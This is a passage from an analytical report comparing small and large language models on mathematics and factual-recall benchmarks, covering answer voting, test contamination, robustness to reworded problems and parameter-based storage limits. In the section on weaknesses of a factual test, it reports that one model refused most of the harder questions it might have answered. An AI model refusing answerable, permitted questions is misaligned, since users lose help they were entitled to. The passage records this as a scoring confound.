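An attempt with one failed claim scores 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so it counts about a third as much as an attempt with no failed claims.

| Valid claims | Average verdict | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

Finally, the method groups equivalent answers, adds up the reliability scores in each group and selects the answer with the highest total. Suppose 20 attempts give the answer 70, each with one failed claim, and 12 give 72 with no failed claims. The totals are 20 × 0.33 = 6.6 for 70 and 12 × 1 = 12 for 72, so the method selects 72. An ordinary majority vote would select 70, as would a vote weighted by the plain average verdict, with totals of 16 and 12. Raising the average to the fifth power reduces the flawed attempts' scores enough for 72 to win.

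Xu and colleagues ran the whole procedure eight times and averaged the results.

| Test | Single answer | With CLR | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 91.4% | 96.7% | 5.3 | 62% |
| AIME26 | 94.3% | 97.1% | 2.8 | 49% |
| HMMT25 | 89.3% | 95.4% | 6.1 | 57% |
| BruMO25 | 93.8% | 99.2% | 5.4 | 87% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4% | 80.6% | 4.2 | 18% |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.2% | 72.9% | 2.7 | 9% |

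CLR removes about half or more of the errors on the four easier mathematics tests, but only 18% on IMO-AnswerBench. Voting corrects occasional mistakes on problems that the model usually solves. If most attempts at a problem share the same wrong answer, the claim checks have to catch the error, and the same model that made the error runs those checks.

Xu and colleagues give no score for an ordinary majority vote over the same 32 attempts, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from checking claims and how much from having 32 attempts to choose from.

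With the extra attempts, VibeThinker-3B also takes more computation than DeepSeek V3.2. By the parameter formula, 32 attempts take more arithmetic than one DeepSeek V3.2 answer once they average about 6,200 tokens on AIME25, or 10,400 on IMO-AnswerBench. A user who tested VibeThinker-3B on 80 logic puzzles, and posted the results on its WeiboAI page, measured about 7,000 tokens per puzzle, including retries to fix the output format. Competition problems probably take many more tokens. Limite averaged 37,825 on HMMT just after it had learned from VibeThinker-3B's solutions. If VibeThinker-3B averages 30,000 tokens, 32 attempts take 58 × 10¹⁴ operations, not counting those needed to check the claims. That is nearly five times DeepSeek V3.2's figure on AIME25 and three times its figure on IMO-AnswerBench.

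The CLR scores should not be compared directly with the single-answer scores of larger models, because those models would also improve with more computation. DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale averages 45,000 tokens per answer on IMO-AnswerBench, compared with 27,000 for the standard V3.2. It scores 84.5%, which is 6.2 points above the standard V3.2 and 3.9 above VibeThinker-3B with CLR. One of its answers takes as much computation as 32 VibeThinker-3B attempts of about 17,000 tokens each. Raschka also recommends keeping CLR results separate from ordinary Pass@1 scores. The right VibeThinker-3B figure for comparing single answers is 76.4%, rather than the 80.6% it scores with CLR.

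Developers can also train a small model to use several attempts. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes prompts that contain a problem and the final parts of several earlier attempts at it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for combining them into one correct solution.

### Earlier claims for repeated sampling

In 2024, several studies argued that small models could make up for their size with more attempts. If answers are equally long, a 3B model can make ten attempts with about the same amount of arithmetic as a dense 30B model uses for one. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) found that smaller models making repeated attempts could outperform larger ones using the same total compute, although each further attempt helped less. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) found that, with the same compute, a smaller model could solve more problems at least once than a larger model,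 and that its attempts could make better training data.

In an extreme example from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Pythia-160M, a model with 0.16 billion parameters, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt per problem. With 10,000 attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct answer for 57% of the problems.

If a model solves a problem on a share p of its attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

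1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p had been 0.27% on every problem, 10,000 attempts would have solved practically all of them. The actual figure was 57%, so p was far lower on many problems. More attempts don't help where p is zero. The study's Pythia models, which had up to 12B parameters, solved nothing on the programming test CodeContests even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

Reaching 57% also requires an answer key or a proof checker to pick out the correct answer among the 10,000 attempts. If the answers are equally long, 10,000 attempts by a 160M model take 23 times as much arithmetic as one attempt by a 70B model.

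### Does size matter more without long reasoning?

There is good reason to expect longer answers to help small models match larger ones. A model computes each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and written steps let it carry intermediate results from one pass to the next. Without written steps, it has to do all its reasoning in a single pass, where more layers and parameters should be a greater advantage.

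Qwen3 can answer with thinking on or off, so the effect of longer reasoning can be tested without changing the parameters. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the off setting places an empty thinking block in the prompt, and the model then responds directly. The response can still include some working, so the test compares longer reasoning with shorter reasoning.

Model size makes less difference to Qwen3's AIME25 scores with thinking off than with it on. Scores are lower with thinking off, which leaves less room for differences in points, but size also makes less difference to the odds (the ratio of right to wrong answers). From 0.6B to 32B, the odds rise 9-fold with thinking off and 15-fold with it on. From 4B to 32B, they rise by 7% with thinking off and 41% with it on.

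Very small models can lose nearly all their accuracy when thinking is off. *Think Twice* (2026) reports on two small models, Praxis and Logos. On AIME26, Logos scores 67.5% with thinking and 6.7% without it, while Praxis drops from 31.3% to zero.

Outside mathematics, the benefit of thinking depends much less on size. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) compared the two modes across the Qwen3.5 family on a test that combines images and text.

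| Qwen3.5 model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 25.2 | 23.1 | −2.1 |
| 4B | 46.0 | 52.3 | 6.4 |
| 9B | 50.2 | 59.2 | 9.1 |
| 122B (10B active) | 59.2 | 66.3 | 7.1 |
| 397B (17B active) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 7.0 |

The gap between the 4B and 397B models is about 16 points in either mode. Similarly, in *IndicIFEval* (2026), a test of instruction-following in Indian languages, thinking added about 5 to 8 points for Qwen3 at every size except 0.6B, where it made almost no difference. The smallest models may be unable to make good use of longer reasoning.

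Scores with thinking off may also understate what a model could have done if its developer had trained it only for short answers. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found that Qwen3 models with thinking off did worse on numerical questions than older Qwen2.5 models of similar or smaller size. It suggests that adding a thinking mode may have weakened the non-thinking mode.

In all of these comparisons, the models could write out at least some of their working. The false-belief test by Trott and colleagues comes closer to ruling this out, because the models did not have to write anything. The gain of about 8 points per tenfold increase in size is evidence that size matters in such conditions, but not that it matters more than in mathematics with long reasoning. The test also involved no mathematics.

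## Do the small models' scores hold up on new and altered problems?

Most small models released before a contest have scored about as well on it as on older contests, so memorised problems do not explain most of their ability. The evidence is weaker for VibeThinker-3B and Limite 1B, because their best-known scores are on contests held before the models were released. Very small models tend to lose more accuracy than larger ones when a problem is reworded or gains extra steps.

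Even without contamination, a model's score may be a poor guide to its ability in other mathematics if its developer trained it very heavily on one style of problem. New problems from the same contest can reveal memorisation, but not this narrow training.

### Contests that took place after the model came out

Balunovic and colleagues designed MathArena to test models on new competition problems, usually within hours or days of the contest. A model that is already public cannot have trained on these problems, and the leaderboard flags any model that was released after the contest. A program marks the answers, a language model checks the marking, and a person settles disagreements.

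Balunovic and colleagues looked for contamination in AIME24 by comparing models' scores on it with their scores on AIME25. One year's exam may be harder than the other's, so they used human results to adjust for difficulty. A model that matches the top tenth of human contestants in one year should do roughly the same in the other. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME24 than this comparison predicts, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored about 40 points higher than predicted. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, which is less prominent and therefore less likely to be in training data.

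DeepSeek released R1 and its distilled models in January 2025, a few weeks before AIME25 and HMMT25. MathArena's results on those competitions are therefore an uncontaminated test of one of the first small models to approach a much larger one in accuracy.

| Model | AIME24, DeepSeek's figures | AIME25, MathArena | HMMT25, MathArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (671B) | 79.8% | 70.0% | 41.7% |
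| Distilled Llama, 70B | 70.0% | 55.0% | 33.3% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 72.6% | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 69.7% | 49.2% | 31.7% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 28.9% | 20.0% | 11.7% |

Every model scored lower on AIME25 than on AIME24, but the 32B model stayed fairly close to R1, trailing it by 7 points on AIME24, 10 on AIME25 and 8 on HMMT25. The 14B model fell further, by 20 points, and no longer matched the 70B model on AIME25. The two were again within 2 points of each other on HMMT25.

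MathArena also independently compared gpt-oss-20B with the May 2025 version of R1, which has 34 times as many parameters. Over four 2025 contests, gpt-oss-20B averaged 80.4% and R1 averaged 81.9%. Both models came out after these contests, so either could have trained on the problems.

AIME26 is a cleaner test than AIME25 for small models released in 2025, because its problems were not yet public. Xu and colleagues' tables include ten models of 3B to 30B parameters released between the two exams. If these models had memorised many AIME25 answers, their scores should have fallen on AIME26.

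| Model | AIME25 | AIME26 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (3B) | 36.7% | 41.0% | +4.3 |
| Hunyuan-4B-Instruct | 66.5% | 57.7% | −8.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 81.3% | 79.0% | −2.3 |
| Olmo-3-Think (7B) | 67.9% | 69.1% | +1.2 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 70.2% | 76.0% | +5.8 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron (7B) | 78.2% | 80.2% | +2.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 68.4% | 73.6% | +5.2 |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning (14B) | 82.9% | 85.0% | +2.1 |
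| gpt-oss-20B | 91.7% | 90.2% | −1.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (30B) | 89.1% | 90.1% | +1.0 |

The ten models gained 0.9 points on average. An easier exam in 2026 could hide a small effect of memorisation, and the scores come from several sources. A large effect is unlikely because only a much easier exam could cancel it out.

New contests can include problems similar to older ones. Balunovic and colleagues searched the internet and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME25 problems, but only one of the HMMT25 problems. Most of these problems were easy, and they judge that the overlap made little difference to the overall results.

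Older AIME problems are much less useful for this purpose. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) removed AIME problems that overlapped with its training or validation data, most of them because they were in DAPO, a public reinforcement learning dataset. This left only 6 of the 60 problems from 2022 and 2023, but all 60 from 2024 and 2025.

### What happens when someone rewords the problem?

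A model that understands a problem should still solve it when the story around it changes. Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) tested this in *MathRobust-LV* with 130 high-school competition problems, half from MATH and half from other contests listed on the Art of Problem Solving (AoPS) website. Two language models each rewrote every problem twice, producing 520 variants, which the researchers checked and corrected by hand. The rewrites changed the names, setting and variable letters but kept the numbers, solution method and answer.

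The table groups the open models by size. It leaves out four that solved fewer than half of the original problems, since they had less accuracy to lose.

| Model size | Number of models | Average loss in points | Smallest to largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B–1.7B | 4 | 6.7 | 2.2 to 11.5 |
| About 4B | 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 to 6.1 |
| 7B–8B | 7 | 2.1 | −1.8 (a gain) to 6.1 |
| 14B | 3 | 2.4 | 1.7 to 3.1 |
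| 30B–32B | 6 | 2.4 | 0.7 to 5.1 |
| 70B | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The average loss in accuracy falls with model size up to about 8B parameters and then levels off. Twenty-four of the 25 models lost accuracy, so the effect is probably real. But if the answers are independent, the standard error of a single model's loss is about 4 points, so most of the losses among the 30B–32B models are too small to distinguish from zero.

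OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B had the largest of the 25 losses, falling 11.5 points from 75.4% to 63.8%. This is nearly three standard errors, but singling out the largest loss makes it look more significant than it is. The 7B model in the same family lost only 0.9 points.

Unclear rewriting may account for some of the losses. In one original problem, the ratio of two dog walkers' pay would be the same under either of two changes. The published rewrite, about two book collectors, describes a ratio that "would remain the same" after either change. A reader could take this to mean that the ratio stays at its present value, which is impossible under the first change unless the unknown is zero. A model that gets this version wrong may have reasoned correctly about an ambiguous question.

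Another weakness is that Kirtane and colleagues limited the open models' answers to about 14,000 tokens, much less than some reasoning models need. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 scored 75.3% on the original problems, 7 points below the older Qwen3-4B, although it does much better than that model on AIME25. It probably ran out of tokens on some problems. If a rewritten problem leads to longer reasoning, the limit could also make a model look less robust than it is.

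Kirtane and colleagues also ran several models on GSM-Symbolic, an earlier set of altered GSM8K problems from Apple. One version changes the wording and numbers but keeps the reasoning the same. Two others add one or two steps. The Qwen3 results show how much the effect of each change depends on model size.

| Qwen3 model | Original GSM8K | New wording and numbers | One extra step | Two extra steps |
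|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 75.0% | 72.1% | 58.2% | 33.4% |
| 1.7B | 89.8% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 71.1% |
| 4B | 95.0% | 91.3% | 88.5% | 83.1% |
| 8B | 94.7% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 87.9% |
| 14B | 96.3% | 93.9% | 92.9% | 89.4% |

Changing the wording and numbers lowered every model's score by 2 to 4 points, with no trend by size. Adding two steps then lowered the 0.6B model's score by another 39 points and the 14B model's by another 5. The smallest models therefore did not depend on the original text much more than the larger ones did. They had far more trouble with longer problems, which reflects limited ability rather than memorisation.

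### Could Qwen2.5 have memorised the answers?

DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models and both VibeThinker models start from Qwen2.5 base models, so any test problems in Qwen2.5's training data could have inflated all their scores. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in autumn 2024, more than three years after MATH became public and several months after AIME24, so the training data could have included both tests. High scores on them are therefore weak evidence of reasoning.

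The base models cannot have trained on AIME25 or any later contest, though they may have seen similar older problems. If the VibeThinker models memorised answers from AIME25 or later contests, they did so in post-training. VibeThinker-1.5B's base model scored 4.3% on AIME25, which is consistent with this.

DeepSeek's distilled models include both Qwen and Llama versions, so comparing them on the rewritten MATH problems gives a rough check for memorisation in Qwen2.5. If Qwen2.5 had memorised MATH and Llama had not, the Qwen models should lose more accuracy when the wording changes. Kirtane and colleagues' results for the 65 MATH problems and their 260 rewrites provide weak evidence of this.

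| Distilled model | Original MATH problems | Rewritten MATH problems | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 86.1% | 78.1% | −8.0 |
| Qwen, 7B | 93.8% | 85.8% | −8.1 |
| Llama, 8B | 86.0% | 82.7% | −3.3 |
| Qwen, 32B | 95.3% | 93.5% | −1.9 |
| Llama, 70B | 92.3% | 92.7% | +0.4 |

The most useful comparison is between the 7B Qwen and 8B Llama models, which are nearly the same size. Qwen lost 8 points on the rewritten problems and Llama lost 3, but with only 65 original problems, the difference could easily be due to chance. Qwen still scored 3 points higher than Llama on the rewritten problems. However, the rewrites kept the original numbers and answers, so memorisation could still have helped the models on some problems.

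The AoPS results show that a small model's high MATH score does not carry over reliably to other competition problems. The distilled 1.5B Qwen model solved 86% of the original MATH problems but only 31% of the AoPS ones, while Qwen3-32B solved 95% and 83%. These drops are not a clean measure of contamination, because more than half of the AoPS problems concern counting and probability, while almost half of the MATH problems are algebra. Balunovic and colleagues found that nearly all models do worse on combinatorics than on algebra. The AoPS problems may also be harder.

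### The dispute over VibeThinker-3B

VibeThinker-3B's 94.3% on AIME26 is open to question because the exam took place in February 2026 and Sina Weibo published the model in June, so it could have trained on the problems. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, two of the larger models it matched, came out before the exam and could not have trained on it. On a 30-problem test, three memorised answers could raise a score from 84% to 94%.

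Xu and colleagues say they removed training material that overlapped with the test sets. They searched for shared n-grams (runs of consecutive words or tokens), which catches direct copies but can miss reworded problems, such as the book-collector version of the dog-walking problem. The risk is greater here because the team created new training problems by rewriting existing ones. A rewritten contest problem could have passed the filter, although there is no direct evidence that one did.

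A second objection, from Raschka, is that the larger models' scores mostly come from other reports rather than from one shared test set-up. MathArena tested six of the same open models on AIME25 and HMMT25, which allows a partial check. In those 12 comparisons, Xu and colleagues' figure is higher six times, lower three times and the same three times. The largest difference is for the Thinking version of Qwen3-235B on HMMT25, where it scores 83.9% in Xu and colleagues' table and 71.7% on MathArena. The comparisons show no sign that the borrowed scores put the larger models at a disadvantage, but they do not cover DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 or Kimi K2.5.

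### New programming problems as evidence

Xu and colleagues also tested VibeThinker-3B on eight LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. The last contest ended about two weeks before the date of their report, which left little time for its problems to enter the training data. The model wrote four independent Python solutions to each of 32 problems, and 123 of the 128 passed all of LeetCode's hidden tests on the first submission.

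VibeThinker-3B's 128 submissions cover only 32 problems, which makes its 96.1% score less precise. Four of its five failures came in one contest, where seven other models also scored exactly 12 out of 16. Most likely, all eight models failed the same hard problem on every attempt. If so, the standard error of VibeThinker-3B's score is about 3 points, nearly twice what it would be for 128 independent problems. The score is therefore statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.2's 95.3%.

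VibeThinker-3B leads GLM-5 by almost 20 points on LeetCode but trails it by 5 on LiveCodeBench and 16 on OJBench. The other models' LeetCode results appear to come from LeetCode's public leaderboard, so differences in settings, such as how long each model could reason, may explain part of this reversal. The LeetCode results are better evidence that VibeThinker-3B can solve new programming problems than that it programs better than GLM-5.

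Programming contests give only indirect evidence about mathematics. Both require multi-step reasoning, and hidden tests make a lucky guess unlikely to pass. But VibeThinker-3B started from a programming model and was separately trained on code with reinforcement learning, so it could solve new programming problems and still have memorised mathematics answers. The LeetCode result makes it less plausible that the model relies on memorisation in general, but doesn't show whether AIME26 problems were in the training data.

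### Independent tests of VibeThinker-3B

Prignano and colleagues closely reproduced the published AIME and HMMT25 scores, so a marking error or a favourable selection of runs is unlikely. They also tested the models on the February 2026 HMMT, which is not in Xu and colleagues' report. VibeThinker-3B scored 79.0% on it, compared with 88.2% on HMMT25 in the same rerun. This drop is weak evidence of memorisation, because each contest has only about 30 problems and the newer one may have been harder. The newer score is still high for a 3B model, but it is about 6 points below that of the 120B Nemotron 3 Super and 13 below that of GLM 5.2.

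ArXivMath, a test based on research papers, gives a better idea of how far VibeThinker-3B's ability extends beyond contests. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later report on MathArena, describes how the test draws new questions each month from papers published the month before. Models must give a definite final answer, and reviewers remove questions that earlier work would make easy to guess. Kimi K2.6 scored 56.2% in MathArena's evaluation, while Prignano and colleagues measured VibeThinker-3B at 29.8%.

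The two evaluations may have used questions from different months, so the 26-point gap is approximate. It is still far larger than the gaps between VibeThinker-3B and the earlier Kimi K2.5 on contest problems, such as Kimi's lead of about 5 points on IMO-AnswerBench. The questions also require knowledge of current research, so a low score does not necessarily mean weak reasoning.

*Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the best models now score 97% on both AIME26 and the February 2026 HMMT. It describes these contests as useful mainly for testing smaller models and new training methods. MathArena built a harder set, the Apex Shortlist, from 2025 contest problems that at least one of four leading models had got wrong at least once. Limite 1B scores well below GLM 5.2 on this set.

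### Private tests compare openness more than size

Private benchmarks keep their problems secret, which makes the problems harder to memorise. Open models have tended to lag further behind closed ones on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because developers of open models train more heavily on public benchmarks, whether deliberately or not. The gap could also have other causes. Balunovic and colleagues note that the creators of private benchmarks sometimes give particular organisations access to the problems, and that a poorly configured hosting service can lower an open model's score.

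Comparisons between leading open models and closed models provide little evidence about small models, because the leading open models are usually among the largest. The gap between a trillion-parameter open model and a closed model of unknown size also does not measure the effect of size.

The same problem arises in *Beyond Benchmarks*, where the gap between open and closed models is wider on written proofs than on final answers. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs, the closed model GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% and the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 60.7%. Claude Opus 4.6, which is also closed, scored 47.0%, so differences in training matter among closed models too.

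A private test can isolate the effect of size only if it includes several sizes from one family, or small and large open models run under the same conditions. Srivastava and colleagues' randomly generated arithmetic problems come close to such a test. Qwen3's scores also flattened above 4B on these problems, so contamination alone does not explain the flattening within that family. But the problems are much easier than olympiad problems.

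### How far each match can be trusted

The evidence is strongest for small models tested on contests held after their release. DeepSeek's 32B distilled model scored within about 10 points of R1 on two such contests. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 also kept most of its high AIME25 score on AIME26, so the earlier score was probably genuine. It matches the original Qwen3-235B on AIME25 but not on HMMT25, where it scores 55.5% and MathArena measured the 235B model at 62.5%.

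VibeThinker-1.5B's lead over the first version of R1 is less secure. R1 came out before AIME25 and HMMT25, and VibeThinker-1.5B came out about nine months after them, so only VibeThinker-1.5B could have trained on the problems. Some contamination could explain its 4-point lead on AIME25, but is less likely to explain its 9-point lead on HMMT25.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain all of VibeThinker-3B's result. The model scores well on several contests, on new programming problems and on IMO-AnswerBench, which uses altered olympiad questions. But a few points gained from contamination would be enough to change whether it matches DeepSeek V3.2 or falls slightly behind. Limite 1B came out in September 2026, so it has the same problem with dates. It was also trained on VibeThinker-3B's solutions, so any test problems in that model's training data could have influenced it too.

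Lean checks Pythagoras-Prover-4B's proofs, which rules out lucky final answers and faulty arguments, but a memorised proof would still pass. The MiniF2F statements have been public for years, so new statements would be a better test of whether the 4B model matches the 671B one. The 2027 AIME will test VibeThinker-3B and Limite 1B on problems that cannot have been in the current versions' training data.

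## Which abilities still depend on size?

In mathematics, VibeThinker-3B scores about as well as a typical 490B open model, based on a line fitted to 20 models' IMO-AnswerBench scores. Factual recall has no comparable exception. In a test of 93 open models, the one furthest above the fitted line for recall scored like a model seven times its size. Scores on broad tests of coding, research and tool use also tend to rise with size, but it is harder to tell how much of that rise is due to size.

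### Why facts take up parameters

A model that has learned to add can compute 347 + 586 without having seen that sum, but it can recall the year a particular bridge opened only if training stored that year in its parameters. Each parameter holds a limited amount of information, so a smaller model can store fewer facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of information a model can hold by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people. A program picked the details at random, so the models could not derive them. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and choosing a birth city from 200 equally likely cities takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. A birth date takes 16.0 bits, a university 8.2, a subject of study 6.6, an employer 8.0 and a pronoun 1, which brings the total to about 48 bits per person.

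Models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter, or one biography for every 24 parameters, when they saw each fact 1,000 times during training. With 100 exposures, they stored only about 1 bit per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that a model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random sequences of tokens, which a model can learn only by memorizing them. If there are 1,024 possible tokens, writing one down takes 10 bits. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half reduces this to 1 bit, so it must have stored the other 9. Adding up these savings and dividing by the number of parameters gives the capacity per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits.

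The usual range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter comes from these two experiments, but the figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter when models had to memorise randomly assigned labels. The models in Morris and colleagues' capacity table have fewer than 7 million parameters, so applying their figure to a trillion-parameter model is a very large extrapolation.

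| Storage | 3B model | 1T model |
|---|---|---|
| At 1 bit per parameter | 3 billion bits | 1 trillion bits |
| At 2 bits per parameter | 6 billion bits (0.75 GB) | 2 trillion bits (250 GB) |
| At 4 bits per parameter | 12 billion bits (1.5 GB) | 4 trillion bits (500 GB) |
| Invented biographies, at 2 bits per parameter | about 126 million | about 42 billion |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, a 3B model could hold about 40% of that amount, and a 1T model could hold more than 140 times that amount.

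Real models hold less knowledge than these figures suggest, because they also use parameters for language and reasoning and because much of their training text is of little use. When seven out of eight training tokens were junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures as they did without the junk. With a special token in front of every useful passage, they stored half as much. Storing each parameter in 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but storing it in 4 bits lowered capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Differences in training data and compression can therefore cause two models of the same size to know very different amounts.

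### A test of obscure facts

Bojie Li of the startup Pine AI looked for this limit in real models. The test in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. A language model wrote most of the easy questions. The harder ones come mainly from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from computer science publication records. Many of the Wikidata questions ask when a museum, journal or university was founded. Those from publication records name a computer scientist and ask for their subfield and one related paper, system, institution or co-author.

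Six "landmark" models, ordered from smallest to largest, define tiers 1 to 6. Each question went into the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly, and tier 7 holds the questions that all six got wrong.

| Tier | First landmark model to answer correctly | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen3-32B | 27.5 |
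| 4 | Qwen3-235B | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1T) | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | 7.7 |
| 7 | none | 2.2 |

A model's score is its average accuracy across the seven tiers, with wrong answers and refusals both earning zero. Across 93 open models from 19 developers, with 135M to 1.6T parameters, the fitted score rises by 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size (R² = 0.91), or 40 points between 3B and 1T.

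A model's storage capacity grows in proportion to its size, but its score grows only with the logarithm of size, because some facts appear in training text far more often than others. A larger model stores rarer facts in its extra capacity, and each further tier of rarity takes several times as many parameters to learn. Size makes little difference in tiers 1 and 7, because even small models can recall most of the facts in tier 1 and few models can recall those in tier 7.

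The test's design partly determines the slope. From Qwen2.5-0.5B to Kimi K2.5, size increases 2,000-fold, or by 3.3 tenfold steps, while the landmark models move up four tiers. Each tier is worth a seventh of the score, so this design should produce a slope of roughly 17 points per tenfold increase in size. The fact that so many other models fall close to the same line is more informative than the slope itself.

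To test how well the factual-recall line generalises, Bojie Li left out each model in turn, refitted the line to the other 92 and estimated the missing model's size from its score. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. The 90% prediction interval is a factor of 3.2 in either direction. A similar calculation from the IMO-AnswerBench line gives an interval of about a factor of ten. A mathematics score is therefore a much poorer guide to a model's size than a factual-recall score.

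Longer reasoning also helps much less with facts than with math. It may help a model retrieve a fact, but it cannot supply one that the model never stored. In 30 pairs of models tested with and without a thinking mode, thinking added 2.3 points on average on factual questions, although DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3. By comparison, gpt-oss-20B gained 45 points on AIME26 when its reasoning effort was raised from low to high.

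A model's recall of a fact depends on how often the fact appears in the training text, as well as on the model's size. On average, 59% of the models tested recognised a computer scientist with at least 10,000 citations, and 7% recognised one with fewer than 100. Across 78 Wikidata questions, the share of models that answered correctly correlated at 0.77 with views of the relevant English Wikipedia page. These results fit Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models store facts better after more exposures.

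### Weaknesses of the test

Some models decline to answer when uncertain, which lowers their scores even on questions they could have answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, scored 51.1%, down from 72.6% for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for 3.7 Sonnet, so the drop probably comes more from refusals than from lost knowledge. Refusals may also explain why the open model Llama 4 Scout, with 109B parameters, scored like an 18B model. The 93-model fit leaves out the worst cases of refusal, so the relationship between size and score looks somewhat tighter than it is for open models in general.

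The use of landmark models is a more serious weakness, because these models, five of which had known sizes, influenced which questions stayed in the test. The test excluded about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark model answered correctly and a larger one did not. Many of these questions may have been ambiguous, but removing them favours questions on which accuracy rises with size. Leaving a landmark model out of the fitted line does not solve this, because the model has already affected the choice of questions.

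Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, examined the study's first version, which deducted points for wrong answers. They found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting the scoring lowered R² from 0.917 to 0.815.

The revised version has no penalty for wrong answers and leaves out 89 faulty questions. The correlation remains strong, with an R² of 0.91, close to the original figure. The size estimates for closed models are much less stable. In a reply to the critique, Bojie Li listed estimates for GPT-5.5 that ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring and on which open models were used to fit the line.

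### Does the link weaken as tests require more reasoning?

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also compares size with developers' published scores on four standard tests. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, MMLU covers school and university subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with more reasoning. The last column gives the R² of Li's own test for the same models, which helps separate the effect of the test from that of the sample.

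| Test | Models | R² against size | R² of Li's test, same models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

The link with size weakens as the tests require more reasoning. SimpleQA is a useful check because its questions were not filtered through Li's ladder of landmark models. But ten models is a very small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for R² runs from 0.64 to 0.98 for SimpleQA, 0.47 to 0.85 for MMLU and 0.24 to 0.74 for GPQA Diamond. The order of the four tests is plausible, but the gaps between neighbouring tests could be due to chance.

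The amount of reasoning a benchmark requires also explains only part of how closely its scores track model size. IMO-AnswerBench requires at least as much reasoning as GPQA Diamond, but its R² for 20 open models was 0.71, the same as for MMLU. Most of those 20 models have had similar training in long reasoning. The GPQA scores come from models released between 2023 and 2026, when scores at a given size rose quickly, so the mix of older and newer training methods weakens the correlation.

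Reasoning scores therefore depend on size, but training can change them far more than it changes factual recall. Xu and colleagues' hypothesis about compressing reasoning broadly predicts this. A model can also look up facts it has not stored, and doing so helped every open model on the Japanese finance exams.

### Inferring size from famous books

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) found a similar link without asking factual questions. The method uses texts found in practically every developer's training data, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and religious works. A tester gives a model fragments of different lengths and counts how often it predicts the next word correctly. Larger models usually predict more words correctly.

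Nikolić combined hundreds of these accuracy figures into a single index, using the weighted sum that best separates the models. A line relating this index to the logarithm of parameter count had an R² of 0.95 for 19 dense open models. A second test checks whether one model is substantially larger than another. About 90% of its positive results were correct (precision), and it detected about 90% of the true size differences (recall).

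The texts were chosen for their popularity, which avoids the main problem with Li's tiers. But the method assumes that all the models saw the texts about equally often, and that size affects the results more than differences in training do. Completing sentences from a famous book also differs from answering questions about obscure facts, so the study supports the storage argument more directly than it supports Li's estimates.

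Nikolić also applied the method to 16 mixture-of-experts models and obtained a valid lower bound on size for each. This result is weaker than the one for dense models, because an estimate far below the true size still counts as a valid lower bound.

### Do total or active parameters matter more?

Total parameters predict factual knowledge better than active parameters do. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, R² is 0.67 for total parameters and 0.41 for active ones.

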